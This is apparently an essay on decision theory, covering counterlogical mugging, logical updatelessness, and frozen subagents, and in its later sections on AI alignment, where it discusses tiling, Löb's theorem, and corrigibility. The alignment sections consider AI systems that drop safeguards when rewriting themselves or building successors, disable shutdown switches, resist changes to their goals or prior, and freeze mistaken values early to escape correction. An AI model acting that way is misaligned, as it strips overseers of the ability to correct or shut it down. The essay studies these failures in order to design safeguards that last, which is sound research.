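Nesov raised this problem in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* by replacing Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega calculates the digit, finds it is 8, and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even one. Before you know the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Once you have calculated the digit, paying just costs you $100. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this problem counterlogical mugging. An agent that pays even after doing the calculation is *logically updateless*.

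The new version is harder for Omega. The result of a coin toss reaches the agent from outside, so Omega can test a copy of the agent by telling it that the coin landed tails. But an agent can calculate a digit for itself. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5, and an agent's program might pay if the digit is odd and refuse if it is even. If Omega simply runs this program, the program will find that the digit is odd and pay, so Omega would reward an agent that never pays when asked.

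Nesov's Omega avoids this by editing a copy of the program. It finds the step that reports whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with "no", and runs the rest. The edited program refuses to pay, so the agent gets nothing.

Dai pointed out in a comment that an agent facing this Omega can't be sure that it isn't the edited copy. If it assigns probability e to being the copy, and cares about the money the original would receive, paying has an expected gain of 10,000e and an expected cost of 100(1 − e), so it should pay if e is above about 1 per cent. Even an updateful agent could accept this argument, but only if it seriously suspects that someone has tampered with its arithmetic.

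### Why a growing agent keeps meeting this case

Discussions of UDT usually assume an agent that can calculate anything instantly. Alexei, the video game player described by Demski and Garrabrant, is such an agent. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he can hold the whole game in his mind, so for any given game he knows which button presses will work.

Emmy is smaller than her world and has to work things out gradually. Any result she reaches could have the same role as the digit. She might calculate that a rival's program will accept a low offer, or that her own plan cannot succeed. She may then want to back out of a bargain she would have accepted before the calculation.

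*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) describes a practical case in which two parties with different goals are building an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight the AI should give each party's utility function, but those weights will probably look wrong once they know how well the AI can satisfy each of them. If one party's goals turn out to take far fewer resources to achieve, an AI that maximises the weighted sum might put all its resources into those goals. The parties could instead let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more, using a formal bargaining rule. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do, as a logically updateless agent would.

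### Digits and primes

Ngo compares two facts that Omega might use: whether the millionth digit of pi is odd, and whether there are infinitely many primes. An agent could be wrong about the digit and otherwise reason just as well, but knowing that there are infinitely many primes is hard to separate from the ability to do advanced mathematics.

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying all the primes on any finite list together and adding 1. The result has a prime factor, and this factor can't be on the list, because dividing the result by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1. An agent that believed there were only finitely many primes would have to reject one of these steps, and much other arithmetic depends on each of them.

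Ngo concludes that "if there were finitely many primes" has no clear meaning. Omega would have to define the phrase, and you would need to know that the definition was fair to you before you promised anything. Ngo answers only "maybe" when asked whether he would still commit to paying.

Even simple arithmetic can cause this trouble. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. In ordinary long multiplication the answer is 38, since the units column gives 8 instead of 9. A computer that multiplies in binary never uses the fact that 3 × 3 is 9, so it would still get 39. Another commenter argued that there is also no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, and that Omega's verdict would depend on Omega's programming.

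If Omega's verdict about an agent is arbitrary, the agent has no reason to pay. As with the coin, paying is the better policy only if Omega judges agents correctly more than 50.5 per cent of the time. If Omega is right half the time, paying is worth $2,450 on average and refusing is worth $2,500.

Omega could also be unfair by choosing a digit that it already knows to be even. This worried some readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, but it is a smaller problem. If Omega picks an even digit a share s of the time and judges agents correctly, paying is worth 10,000(1 − s) − 100s on average, which is positive until s reaches about 99 per cent. One reader suggested that Omega toss a coin to decide whether to ask for money on odd or on even digits, which would bring back the ordinary mugging.

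A reader of Ngo's thread would first trace every place where an agent depends on a fact, and then ask how the agent's behaviour varies with that fact. The reader thought it a mistake to start by asking what would happen if the fact were false, because a program may depend on it in several places, and changing only some of them produces a broken counterfactual. Suppose a program calculates the digit once to decide whether to pay, and again to check the first result. If Omega edits only the first calculation, the results won't match and the program will stop, so Omega will learn nothing about whether the program pays.

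This gives Omega a method for the digit, which may enter the program in only one or two places, but the fact that there are infinitely many primes would enter through most of the mathematics the agent knows. Nesov argued in 2009 that surgery on such a pervasive fact is harder but not different in kind, though nobody has shown how to perform it.

### Binding against computed facts

One answer is that an agent should be logically updateless. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argues this from a designer's point of view. If you now think the millionth digit is equally likely to be odd or even, you probably want to write an AI that will pay if the digit is even, including when someone shows it a proof of that. But to the AI, this may feel like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. Ngo also thinks a theory will eventually have to treat logical and empirical updates together, because they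 involve roughly the same type of thinking.

The agent then needs a prior over mathematical statements. It can't consistently be certain of the axioms and give the digit an even chance of being odd, because the axioms determine the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* tries scoring each complete theory, including inconsistent ones, by the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. A consistent theory scores 1, and a statement gets the highest score of any theory that contains it. But Omega still has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different, and the attempt ran into trouble at that step.

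A commenter on the earlier post proposed a rule based on the length of proofs. Suppose the digit is odd. The statements "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are then both true, because in logic a false premise implies anything. If the agent's program clearly pays on even digits, the first statement has a short proof, while proving the second requires calculating the digit. Under the proposed rule, Omega should go by the statement with the shorter proof.

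The rule fails if calculating the digit is as easy as proving what the agent will do. Its proposer suggested that paying may not be right in such cases anyway, since an agent that had always known the fact would never have made a commitment that depended on the fact being false. This fits the common intuition that the case for paying is stronger for a very distant digit of pi than for an early one.

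*On Functional Decision Theory* finds a similar gap in that theory, which requires an agent to suppose that its algorithm returns an output it does not return. The theory gives no method for calculating probabilities under this mathematically false supposition. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given act, which is true of some possible agents. That might help it compare its own acts, but it would not help with the digits of pi, which are the same in every possible world.

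Logical updatelessness also changes what the earliest agent has to do. For a coin flip, it can write down "pay on tails" and leave later selves to follow the instruction. For mathematical facts, it cannot list everything its later selves might prove, so it must hand control to a more capable program that it does not fully understand. One researcher therefore regards logical updatelessness as a delegation problem, like Emmy's problem of building a successor she can trust. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent can achieve full logical updatelessness, rather than only the partial version that policy selection provides.

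### Updating on computations only

In the discussion of Soto's post, one commenter proposed that agents should use everything they compute but choose their policy as if they had observed nothing. Such an agent pays Omega when the outcome depends on a coin flip but refuses when it depends on a digit of pi. The commenter argued that it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which would limit commitment races, and that it could still cooperate in the most common Newcomb-like problems. It would do badly in a world full of counterlogical muggings, but the commenter doubted that these are common. An agent that expected one could commit itself in another way, such as by building another agent.

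Soto replied that no sharp line separates computation from observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine. The commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent observes the world through a channel and that anything it works out internally is computation.

That definition is clear enough to program, but it oddly makes an agent's choice depend on how the agent learns a fact. An agent that reads a digit of pi from a calculator's screen has observed it and will pay Omega, while an agent that computes the same digit itself will refuse. An agent that expected a mugging would therefore have a reason to use the calculator instead of computing the digit itself, although the proposal was meant to stop agents from avoiding thought.

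Soto was more worried that other agents would not adopt the rule. Suppose Ann and Ben are playing Chicken. Ann commits to going straight whatever she later works out, while Ben updates on all his computations. Ben realizes that Ann will go straight, so he swerves and she wins. Soto would follow the rule if he were very sure that everyone else would, but he expects some agents to start with different priors and commit early. The commenter asked for a realistic bargaining case in which logical updatelessness helps. Ann's gain is an example, though it depends on Ben not having also committed to going straight.

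The rule also fails in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can calculate what a weaker predictor has put in the closed box, because an agent that updates on this calculation gets only $1,000. Building another agent would help only if the first agent did it before the calculation, and Soto points out that an agent that commits this early hasn't yet thought much about anything. The commenter accepted these losses to avoid the "mess" of logical updatelessness.

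### Keeping a fact from one subagent

The reader who told Ngo that UDT makes a single choice had a third answer, which was that work on logical updatelessness mistakenly treats a fact as unknown to the whole agent, or unknown to it up to a certain stage. One small subagent can be ignorant of the fact while the rest of the agent knows it. The subagent may learn the fact later, or another subagent may compute it. A small subagent also need not know everything the whole agent wants.

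Suppose that, before calculating the digit, an agent puts a small subagent in charge of answering Omega. This subagent knows the terms of the offer and considers the digit equally likely to be odd or even. The rest of the agent calculates the digit and uses it wherever it helps. When Omega asks for $100, the subagent pays. Unlike a frozen subagent, it can keep learning about other things, such as whether Omega is honest.

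This arrangement also makes Omega's test easier. The subagent's answer doesn't depend on the digit, so Omega can run the subagent without imagining that pi is different. Omega must still check that the rest of the agent can't overrule the subagent.

The fact that there are infinitely many primes is harder to hide in this way. A subagent that could follow Euclid's proof would have to avoid ever finding it. One too simple to follow the proof could not judge the offer for itself, and someone would have to tell it how likely the fact was. It pays if it gives the favourable case a probability above about 1 per cent, so whoever supplies that probability decides whether it pays.

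The agent also has to set up the subagent before it knows the digit, because afterwards it can see that an ignorant subagent will cost it $100. Soto made a similar objection to a commenter who wanted to design software that dangerous information could not harm. He called the commenter's proposals "cognitive sandboxes" and argued that they only move the problem, because the agent must still decide what to keep inside them. He conceded that they might work for the priors that people actually have.

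Another comment on LessWrong suggests why an agent might cooperate even after learning the digit. In its example, O, E and U negotiate. O knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, E knows that it is even, and U doesn't know. U has to take E seriously, and O has to take U seriously, so O can care about E indirectly even though E cannot exist. The argument persuades O only if O already cares what it would have wanted when it was ignorant, and an updateful agent does not.

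### A contract that is itself an agent

The same reader extends the idea to two agents with different values, A and B, which can each give some influence to the same small subagent, C. An example is the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing.

1. A and B each consider adopting C, a program small enough for both to understand. Until they adopt it, C has no influence on either of them.
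2. A chooses a rule, P, for how C's advice will affect what A does. From then on A behaves as P(C), and its commitment is to keep this true. B chooses a rule of its own, Q, and becomes Q(C).
3. C decides what to advise. It takes P and Q into account wherever it is running.
4. A and B each apply their rule to C's advice.

In the simplest case, both rules are "do what C advises", and C gives everyone the same advice. A and B get $2 each if C advises cooperation and $1 each if it advises defection, so C advises cooperation if it cares about either of them. Without C, A would reason that defecting pays $1 more whatever B does.

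A does not have to give C complete control. Suppose C cares only about B's money and can give A and B different advice. If both always obey, C will tell A to cooperate and B to defect, which gives B $3 and A nothing. A can prevent this by following C's advice only if C tells B to cooperate, and defecting otherwise.

| C's advice to A | C's advice to B | B gets, if A always obeys | B gets, under A's new rule |
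|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | $2 | $2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | $3 | $1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | $0 | $0 |
| Defect | Defect | $1 | $1 |

Under the new rule, C does best for B by telling both to cooperate, so A gets $2. A changes what B does by changing C's incentives, without having to predict how B would respond to each of A's acts.

For this to work, the copy of C inside B must also take A's rule into account. If C learned P only by observing A from inside, the two copies would know different things and might give conflicting advice. So the reader wants C to know something about P updatelessly, as part of the problem it is solving.

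The arrangement resembles program equilibrium, but it can work even if A and B are too complicated to understand each other, as long as both understand C. They may not need to share a subagent. Each could build its own, small enough for the other to understand and designed to coordinate with it. The reader compares such subagents to assurance contracts, in which each party promises to contribute if the others do.

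UDT is then a special case where A is an agent after a coin lands heads, B is the same agent after it lands tails, and C is their shared past self. Agents with less in common have to find another C, and each may prefer one that favours itself.

### The Buddha as adviser

Buddha Decision Theory, Ngo's idea of keeping the commitments the Buddha would have made for you, gives this role to a third party. Ngo regards one's past self as the clearest *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Two possible versions of Ngo, one after heads and one after tails, can easily settle on "past Richard". A stranger has no reason to choose past Richard, but might also follow the Buddha.

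The Buddha is a less obvious choice for Ngo's copies, because some of them may never have thought of following him, and this makes it harder for Ngo to cooperate with them. Following the Buddha can also cost Ngo money when their interests differ. Suppose the Buddha would have Ngo pay Omega after tails but give away $4,000 of his winnings after heads. The policy would then be worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $6,000 = $2,950 to Ngo, instead of $4,950.

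Ngo also sketched how two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma might choose an adviser. Each must commit to following one adviser from a list that includes each player's past self and the Buddha. For each adviser, one player estimates whom the other will follow if the first follows that adviser, and then picks the adviser with the highest expected value.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the Buddha advises cooperation and each player's past self advises defection. Let b₁ be the probability that the other player follows the Buddha if you do, and b₀ the probability that they follow him if you don't. Your expected payoffs in dollars are:

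Follow the Buddha: 2b₁

Follow your past self: 3b₀ + 1 × (1 − b₀) = 1 + 2b₀

Following the Buddha is better only if b₁ exceeds b₀ by more than one half, so your choice must be strong evidence of the other player's choice. If the Buddha's followers could recognise one another and cooperated only among themselves, following him would be worth 1 + b₁ and following your past self would be worth 1. Following him would then be better if there were any chance of meeting another follower.

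Ngo considered why the players shouldn't just estimate how their acts are correlated. He suggested that it may be easier to judge whether two agents would make the same high-level commitment than whether they would make the same move. The reader replied that committing to become a program gives the players many more options than cooperating or defecting, and that these programs can reason about one another. But the players may not know how the programs will behave, so they can't easily calculate each one's expected value. Their choice of adviser then also depends on logical uncertainty.

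The agent must also decide what its adviser, whoever he is, should be allowed to know. A Buddha who cared only about Ngo's money and knew that the digit was even would tell him to keep his $100. He would recommend paying only if he judged the offer as Ngo's past self did, without relying on knowledge of the digit. His followers would also have to agree on what he would have said about Omega, and sincere followers might disagree.

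Nobody in the thread gave a general method for choosing P, said what C should value, or explained how agents with different values would settle on the same C. The reader said that work on programs that reason about each other's code has found some cases where they cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that it has been hard to say anything both meaningful and flexible about agents with different values in other situations. Ngo had begun to suspect that solving UDT2 would also mean solving politics and sociology, and he wondered whether anyone could find toy problems simple enough to state these ideas formally.

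## What self-binding means for aligning an AI system

An agent that gives a vote to a frozen subagent, or to an adviser like the Buddha, gains nothing if the rest of the agent later takes that vote away. Safeguards in AI systems can be lost in the same way. A company might train a system to report its own mistakes and shut down on request, but the system could remove these safeguards when it rewrites itself, or leave them out of a system it helps build. *AI alignment* research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, so it has to deal with their successors too.

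AI systems already do part of this building. PostTrainBench scores AI agents on how much they can improve an openly available language model by training it further. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent in September 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 per cent in March 2026, and an agent called Locus, running on Opus 5, had reached 44.7 per cent by August. These scores measure skill at training, not whether an agent would pass its safeguards on to the model it trains.

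### Safeguards that survive a rewrite

Demski argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers are effectively in a fight with it, because they must never give it that chance. Even if nobody plans to let a system modify itself, he therefore wants safeguards that it would choose to keep. Small risks add up over generations of successors, so a safeguard with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each generation has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20.

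Researchers say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them would not want to change them, so they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define this in terms of trust. An earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if, given a list of possible changes, it would not prefer to make any of them. Causal decision theory (CDT) does not tile, because a CDT agent that expects a predictor to scan it will first change itself to one-box. The same definition applies to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and to an AI system deciding whether to let people act without interference.

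A safeguard rarely passes from a system to its successors by itself. Suppose a system always reports its mistakes but will accept any successor that scores higher on a programming test. The successor might not report mistakes, because the system doesn't check for that when choosing it. For the safeguard to last, each successor must also inherit the reasoning that keeps it in place.

An AI system can easily copy itself, and an exact copy keeps every safeguard. Changing the copy's goals without damaging its abilities would probably take a new round of training, which would give the system an alignment problem of its own. This difficulty offers some protection, but a system has to change something to produce a more capable successor.

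### The Löbian obstacle

The first research on tiling, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013, dealt with agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Such agents are limited by the logician Martin Löb's theorem about formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. If PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA can already prove S. PA therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, because this would cover false statements like 0 = 1, and PA would then prove those as well.

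*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a toy model to show how this affects the choice of a successor. A program, X, must say whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. X can look up whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves any given statement.

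Saying yes to chocolate stands in for a safeguard. Suppose X always says yes, and accepts Y only if PA proves that Y is a winner. X is then a winner itself, as long as PA proves only truths. But it rejects an exact copy of itself, for the following reason:

1. To accept its copy, X needs a proof in PA that X is a winner.
2. X accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner, so this proof must show that all those programs really are winners.
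3. Let N be a program that says no to chocolate. PA would have to prove "if PA proves that N is a winner, then N is a winner".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA would then also prove that N is a winner, which is false.
5. If PA proves only truths, the proof that X needs does not exist.

X could instead accept only programs with exactly its own source code, but then it would reject a version with one harmless change. A looser rule is to accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts its copy, but also accepts N. If PA proved "if X is a winner, then N is a winner", X would accept N and be a loser, so the statement would be true because its premise is false. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA can prove that the statement is true if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the statement, so X accepts N and loses.

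A third rule, which works, is based on how many steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X never loses in one step, because it always says yes to chocolate, so no program it accepts loses in one step either. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and the same argument rules out every larger number of steps. X accepts its own copy and many modified versions of itself, and it rejects N.

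Real safeguards are harder to state than a taste for chocolate, and no real system can look up every proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds another obstacle, Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible change to a program whether the change is an improvement. The paper replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

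Checking that a successor has the same goals may not be enough either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a kind of drift in which a system's true score falls because it improves a proxy that differs from the real objective. This can happen without its goals changing.

### When updateless agents tile

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach and thinks expected utility describes agents better. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport ask when a UDT agent would choose not to modify itself.

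In this model, an agent's observations include its memory. A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to certain other observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. Every policy π therefore has an *effective policy*, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Suppose a robot would normally ignore an alarm, but on Monday it rewires itself to stop when the alarm sounds. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself on Monday and then stop when the alarm sounds.

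The first result concerns UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies. It assumes that the problem is fair in Arbital's sense, so that for the agent's utility U:

E[U | the agent's policy is π] = E[U | the agent's policy is eff(π)].

A policy that involves self-modification is then never better than its own effective policy, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because a single calculation determines everything the agent will do, and no earlier self has to trust a later one. Actual agents have to think again when they reach a new situation, so researchers want tiling results to satisfy the *Vingean principle*, which requires the results to hold even if the earlier agent can't predict what the later one will do.

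UDT 1.0 fits this requirement better because it chooses one action at a time, but it can have a reason to self-modify because it has trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks its other press is probably red, it may press red, just as it took the smaller sum in the coin game. It would get $10 if it could press green and also force the other press to be green.

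Demski and colleagues give two results for UDT 1.0. One simply assumes that such traps do not arise, which they find unsatisfying because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. In the other, the agent reasons about its decision procedure. Consider an action that would force the agent to do b later:

Value of forcing b
= value of the outwardly identical action now, and b later
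≤ value of the best ordinary action now, and the best action later
≤ value of the best ordinary action now, and whatever UDT 1.0 picks later
= value of the best ordinary action now.

The equality on the second line is another fairness assumption. The third line holds because a maximum is at least as large as each value it is taken over. The fourth line requires the agent to value its later choice as highly as if it could make the best choice for both occasions now, and to expect that the two decisions will not clash. The last line requires the agent to know that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not which action it will take.

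Demski and colleagues compare the assumption about the value of the later choice to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. In the proof, each modification can also change only one later response. They call their results mathematical sketches and expect even the improved versions they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

Later work has tried to relax some of these assumptions. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, the first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class that always worked, while a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the chess-move assumption by allowing an error whose average shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

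A reader in the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT* doubted that forcing an action would be worth the same as taking it later. A person's decision to program an AI to take some action is evidence mainly about what other people decide, but if the AI makes the same choice for itself a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power, that choice is evidence mainly about other superintelligent systems. An earlier agent might therefore want to stop its successor from acting on correlations that the earlier agent does not share. Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, so the useful question is when an agent tiles.

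Even where the assumptions hold, they don't guarantee that an agent will keep its safeguards. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may still do so if it is indifferent, so it could delete a safeguard that doesn't affect its expected utility. If a shutdown switch lowers expected utility under the agent's prior, the best policy may be to disable the switch, which the agent can do without modifying its decision procedure.

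### Paying for worlds that the makers know are unreal

A critic of UDT who works in algorithmic information theory accepts that a capable agent would stop updating if it could, but sees no strong reason for it to set aside what it already knows. Supporters of UDT ask why anyone should build an agent that updates if it will want to stop as soon as possible. He answers that the designers already know a great deal about the world and want an agent that does well in it.

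Suppose Omega tossed its coin yesterday and it landed tails. Today a company switches on an AI whose prior gives heads and tails equal chances, and Omega asks the AI for $100. Paying is worth $4,950 according to the AI's prior, but the company believes it is a certain loss of $100. A UDT agent with a very broad prior might make payments like this for the sake of many worlds that its makers know aren't real, which the critic calls a tax on our universe.

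As with Lizard World, more evidence does not fix the problem. Suppose the makers give some claim a prior probability of 0.9 and the AI gives it 0.1, and both then see evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true. If both update, the AI's probability rises to 0.991 and the makers' to 0.9999, so they almost agree. A UDT agent that sees the same evidence still weighs its policies using its prior of 0.1. Wherever one world's payoffs depend on what the agent does in another, the original disagreement remains for as long as the agent exists.

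The critic concludes that such an agent is, in a sense, not corrigible. *Corrigibility*, a LessWrong reference page, defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't interfere with what we would intuitively see as attempts to correct it, or to correct our mistakes in building it, even when it appears to have reasons to interfere. A more strongly corrigible agent would also help, for example by rebuilding its shutdown button if something destroyed it. An agent with a lucky prior might become powerful enough to outpace its rivals even while spending resources on other worlds. The critic would count this as a failure of alignment, because those resources would be ours and we don't care about those worlds.

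Paying Omega is not itself interference, and a UDT agent could have a prior that favours obeying a shutdown request. The charge is stronger when the makers try to change the prior, because the agent judges their attempt by the prior they want to replace and may expect the change to make things worse. An updateful agent with fixed goals can also resist a change to its goals, because it judges the change by its current ones, though evidence can still correct its beliefs.

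### Newer priors and borrowed ones

The objection is strongest against an agent whose prior is much older than its makers' knowledge. The makers could instead base the prior on everything they know on the day they switch the AI on. The AI would then refuse to pay for a coin flipped the day before but would pay for one flipped the day after, a bargain the makers themselves would have accepted that day. The critic similarly suggests that people who want to be updateless use a reasonably recent set of beliefs. But nothing the makers learn after the launch would change the AI's prior, and nobody could write down everything they know.

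Designers can sometimes build a question into the prior without knowing the answer. In an example from the discussion of open-mindedness, one envelope holds $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and only a long computation can determine which envelope holds the $100. The designers give a UDT agent a prior on which the $100 is in whichever envelope the computation picks. If the agent has time, it runs the computation and opens that envelope. If not, it leaves both closed, since opening one at random would lose $4,950 on average. Demski replied that this can fail if the prior also includes worlds like Lizard World.

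In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski hopes that open-minded updatelessness will let designers align an AI with a prior they cannot yet state. Existing models of value learning let a system pursue human values it does not know, but they assume that people know those values. He wants a theory that also covers people who are unsure of their values, and suspects it will offer a clear solution to the problem of corrigibility. He has not yet worked out this theory.

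The critic would keep a system from modifying itself until it has matured, or design it to trust only its designers to change its code. He accepts that the first plan means building an agent that does not tile, which creates the conflict Demski wants to avoid. That conflict may be brief if an immature system cannot find changes that look worthwhile. But a system that can train other models, as Locus can, might produce a successor without changing its own code.

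### When to freeze a value

Ngo's frozen subagents give designers an option between keeping the whole prior and revising all of it. A commitment can cover values, so designers could freeze the part of a system that holds a particular value while the rest keeps learning. Freezing that part early would preserve any flaws it had at the time, but if nothing is frozen, a clever enough argument might lead the system to give up anything, including its willingness to let people correct it.

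To see how the timing matters, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a system seriously misunderstands some value at launch, and that this chance halves every year as it learns. In each year before the freeze, there is also a 5 per cent chance that someone permanently argues it out of the value. If these risks are independent, the chance of freezing a bad version after t years is

1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.5ᵗ) × 0.95ᵗ.

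| Years before the freeze | Chance of freezing a bad version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 24.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 23.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |

With these invented figures, waiting two or three years is best, and waiting ten is as bad as not waiting at all. Nobody knows the rates for an actual system, and they probably differ from one value to another. A rule against deceiving developers may be worth freezing early, because a system that has lost that rule can hide its other errors. People still disagree about how much animals or future generations matter, so freezing a view on those questions early would be riskier.

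Corrigibility is another candidate for an early freeze, since it lets people correct the rest later. But giving the frozen subagent a share of the vote may not protect it. Suppose that subagent scores resisting shutdown at −100, the learning subagents score it at +5, and all of them score complying at 0. The system complies if the frozen subagent has more than about 5 per cent of the vote. If someone then convinces the learning subagents that resisting is worth 10,000, the frozen one needs more than 99 per cent. A veto would work in both cases, but it would also make the system obey an impostor who gained access to the shutdown command.

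The learning subagents might also delete the frozen one, so the designers need some assurance that the system as a whole will prefer to keep it, as well as a voting rule. Demski hopes to use bargaining and voting theory to design an AI that serves several people without causing an outcome that is catastrophic by any one person's values, and he wants to know how much strategic voting could distort the result. The same questions arise within a single agent that has frozen subagents.

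### Who decides when to freeze

Designers can freeze a value before the system can resist or argue with them, but at that stage they know little about how the system will apply the value in situations they have not imagined. They may freeze their own prejudices or commercial interests along with it. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while everything below it can change and become very powerful. Demski doubted that this avoids the problem. Without understanding what the algorithm is doing, nobody can rule out that learning will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement.

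If the system chooses when to bind itself, it can use knowledge of its own learning that its designers lack. But it has a reason to hurry, because it would count a later change to its goals as a loss, like the realistic agents in the theorems on self-modification. Competition adds to the pressure, as in Kokotajlo's example, where two AI systems bind themselves after only brief thought. A system with mistaken values could therefore freeze them at once, leaving its makers no chance to correct it.

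An oversight body could freeze values one at a time after testing them, and unfreeze any that turned out badly. The system would have to remain corrigible throughout, and the overseers might have to judge reasoning that is better than their own. MATS, a research mentoring programme, says in its profile *Abram Demski* that he is working on a formal version of this difficulty. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress by AI, and asks when one should trust the other.

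The power to unfreeze values could become a target. An argument that cannot change a frozen subagent might still persuade the people who can release it, and a group that took control of the oversight body could remove safeguards for its own purposes. Requiring several bodies to agree would make both harder, but it would slow legitimate corrections. Suppose three bodies must all agree, each recognises a real mistake 80 per cent of the time, and a manipulator can win over each one 10 per cent of the time. If their judgements are independent, a manipulator would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but the bodies would leave almost half of real mistakes in place.
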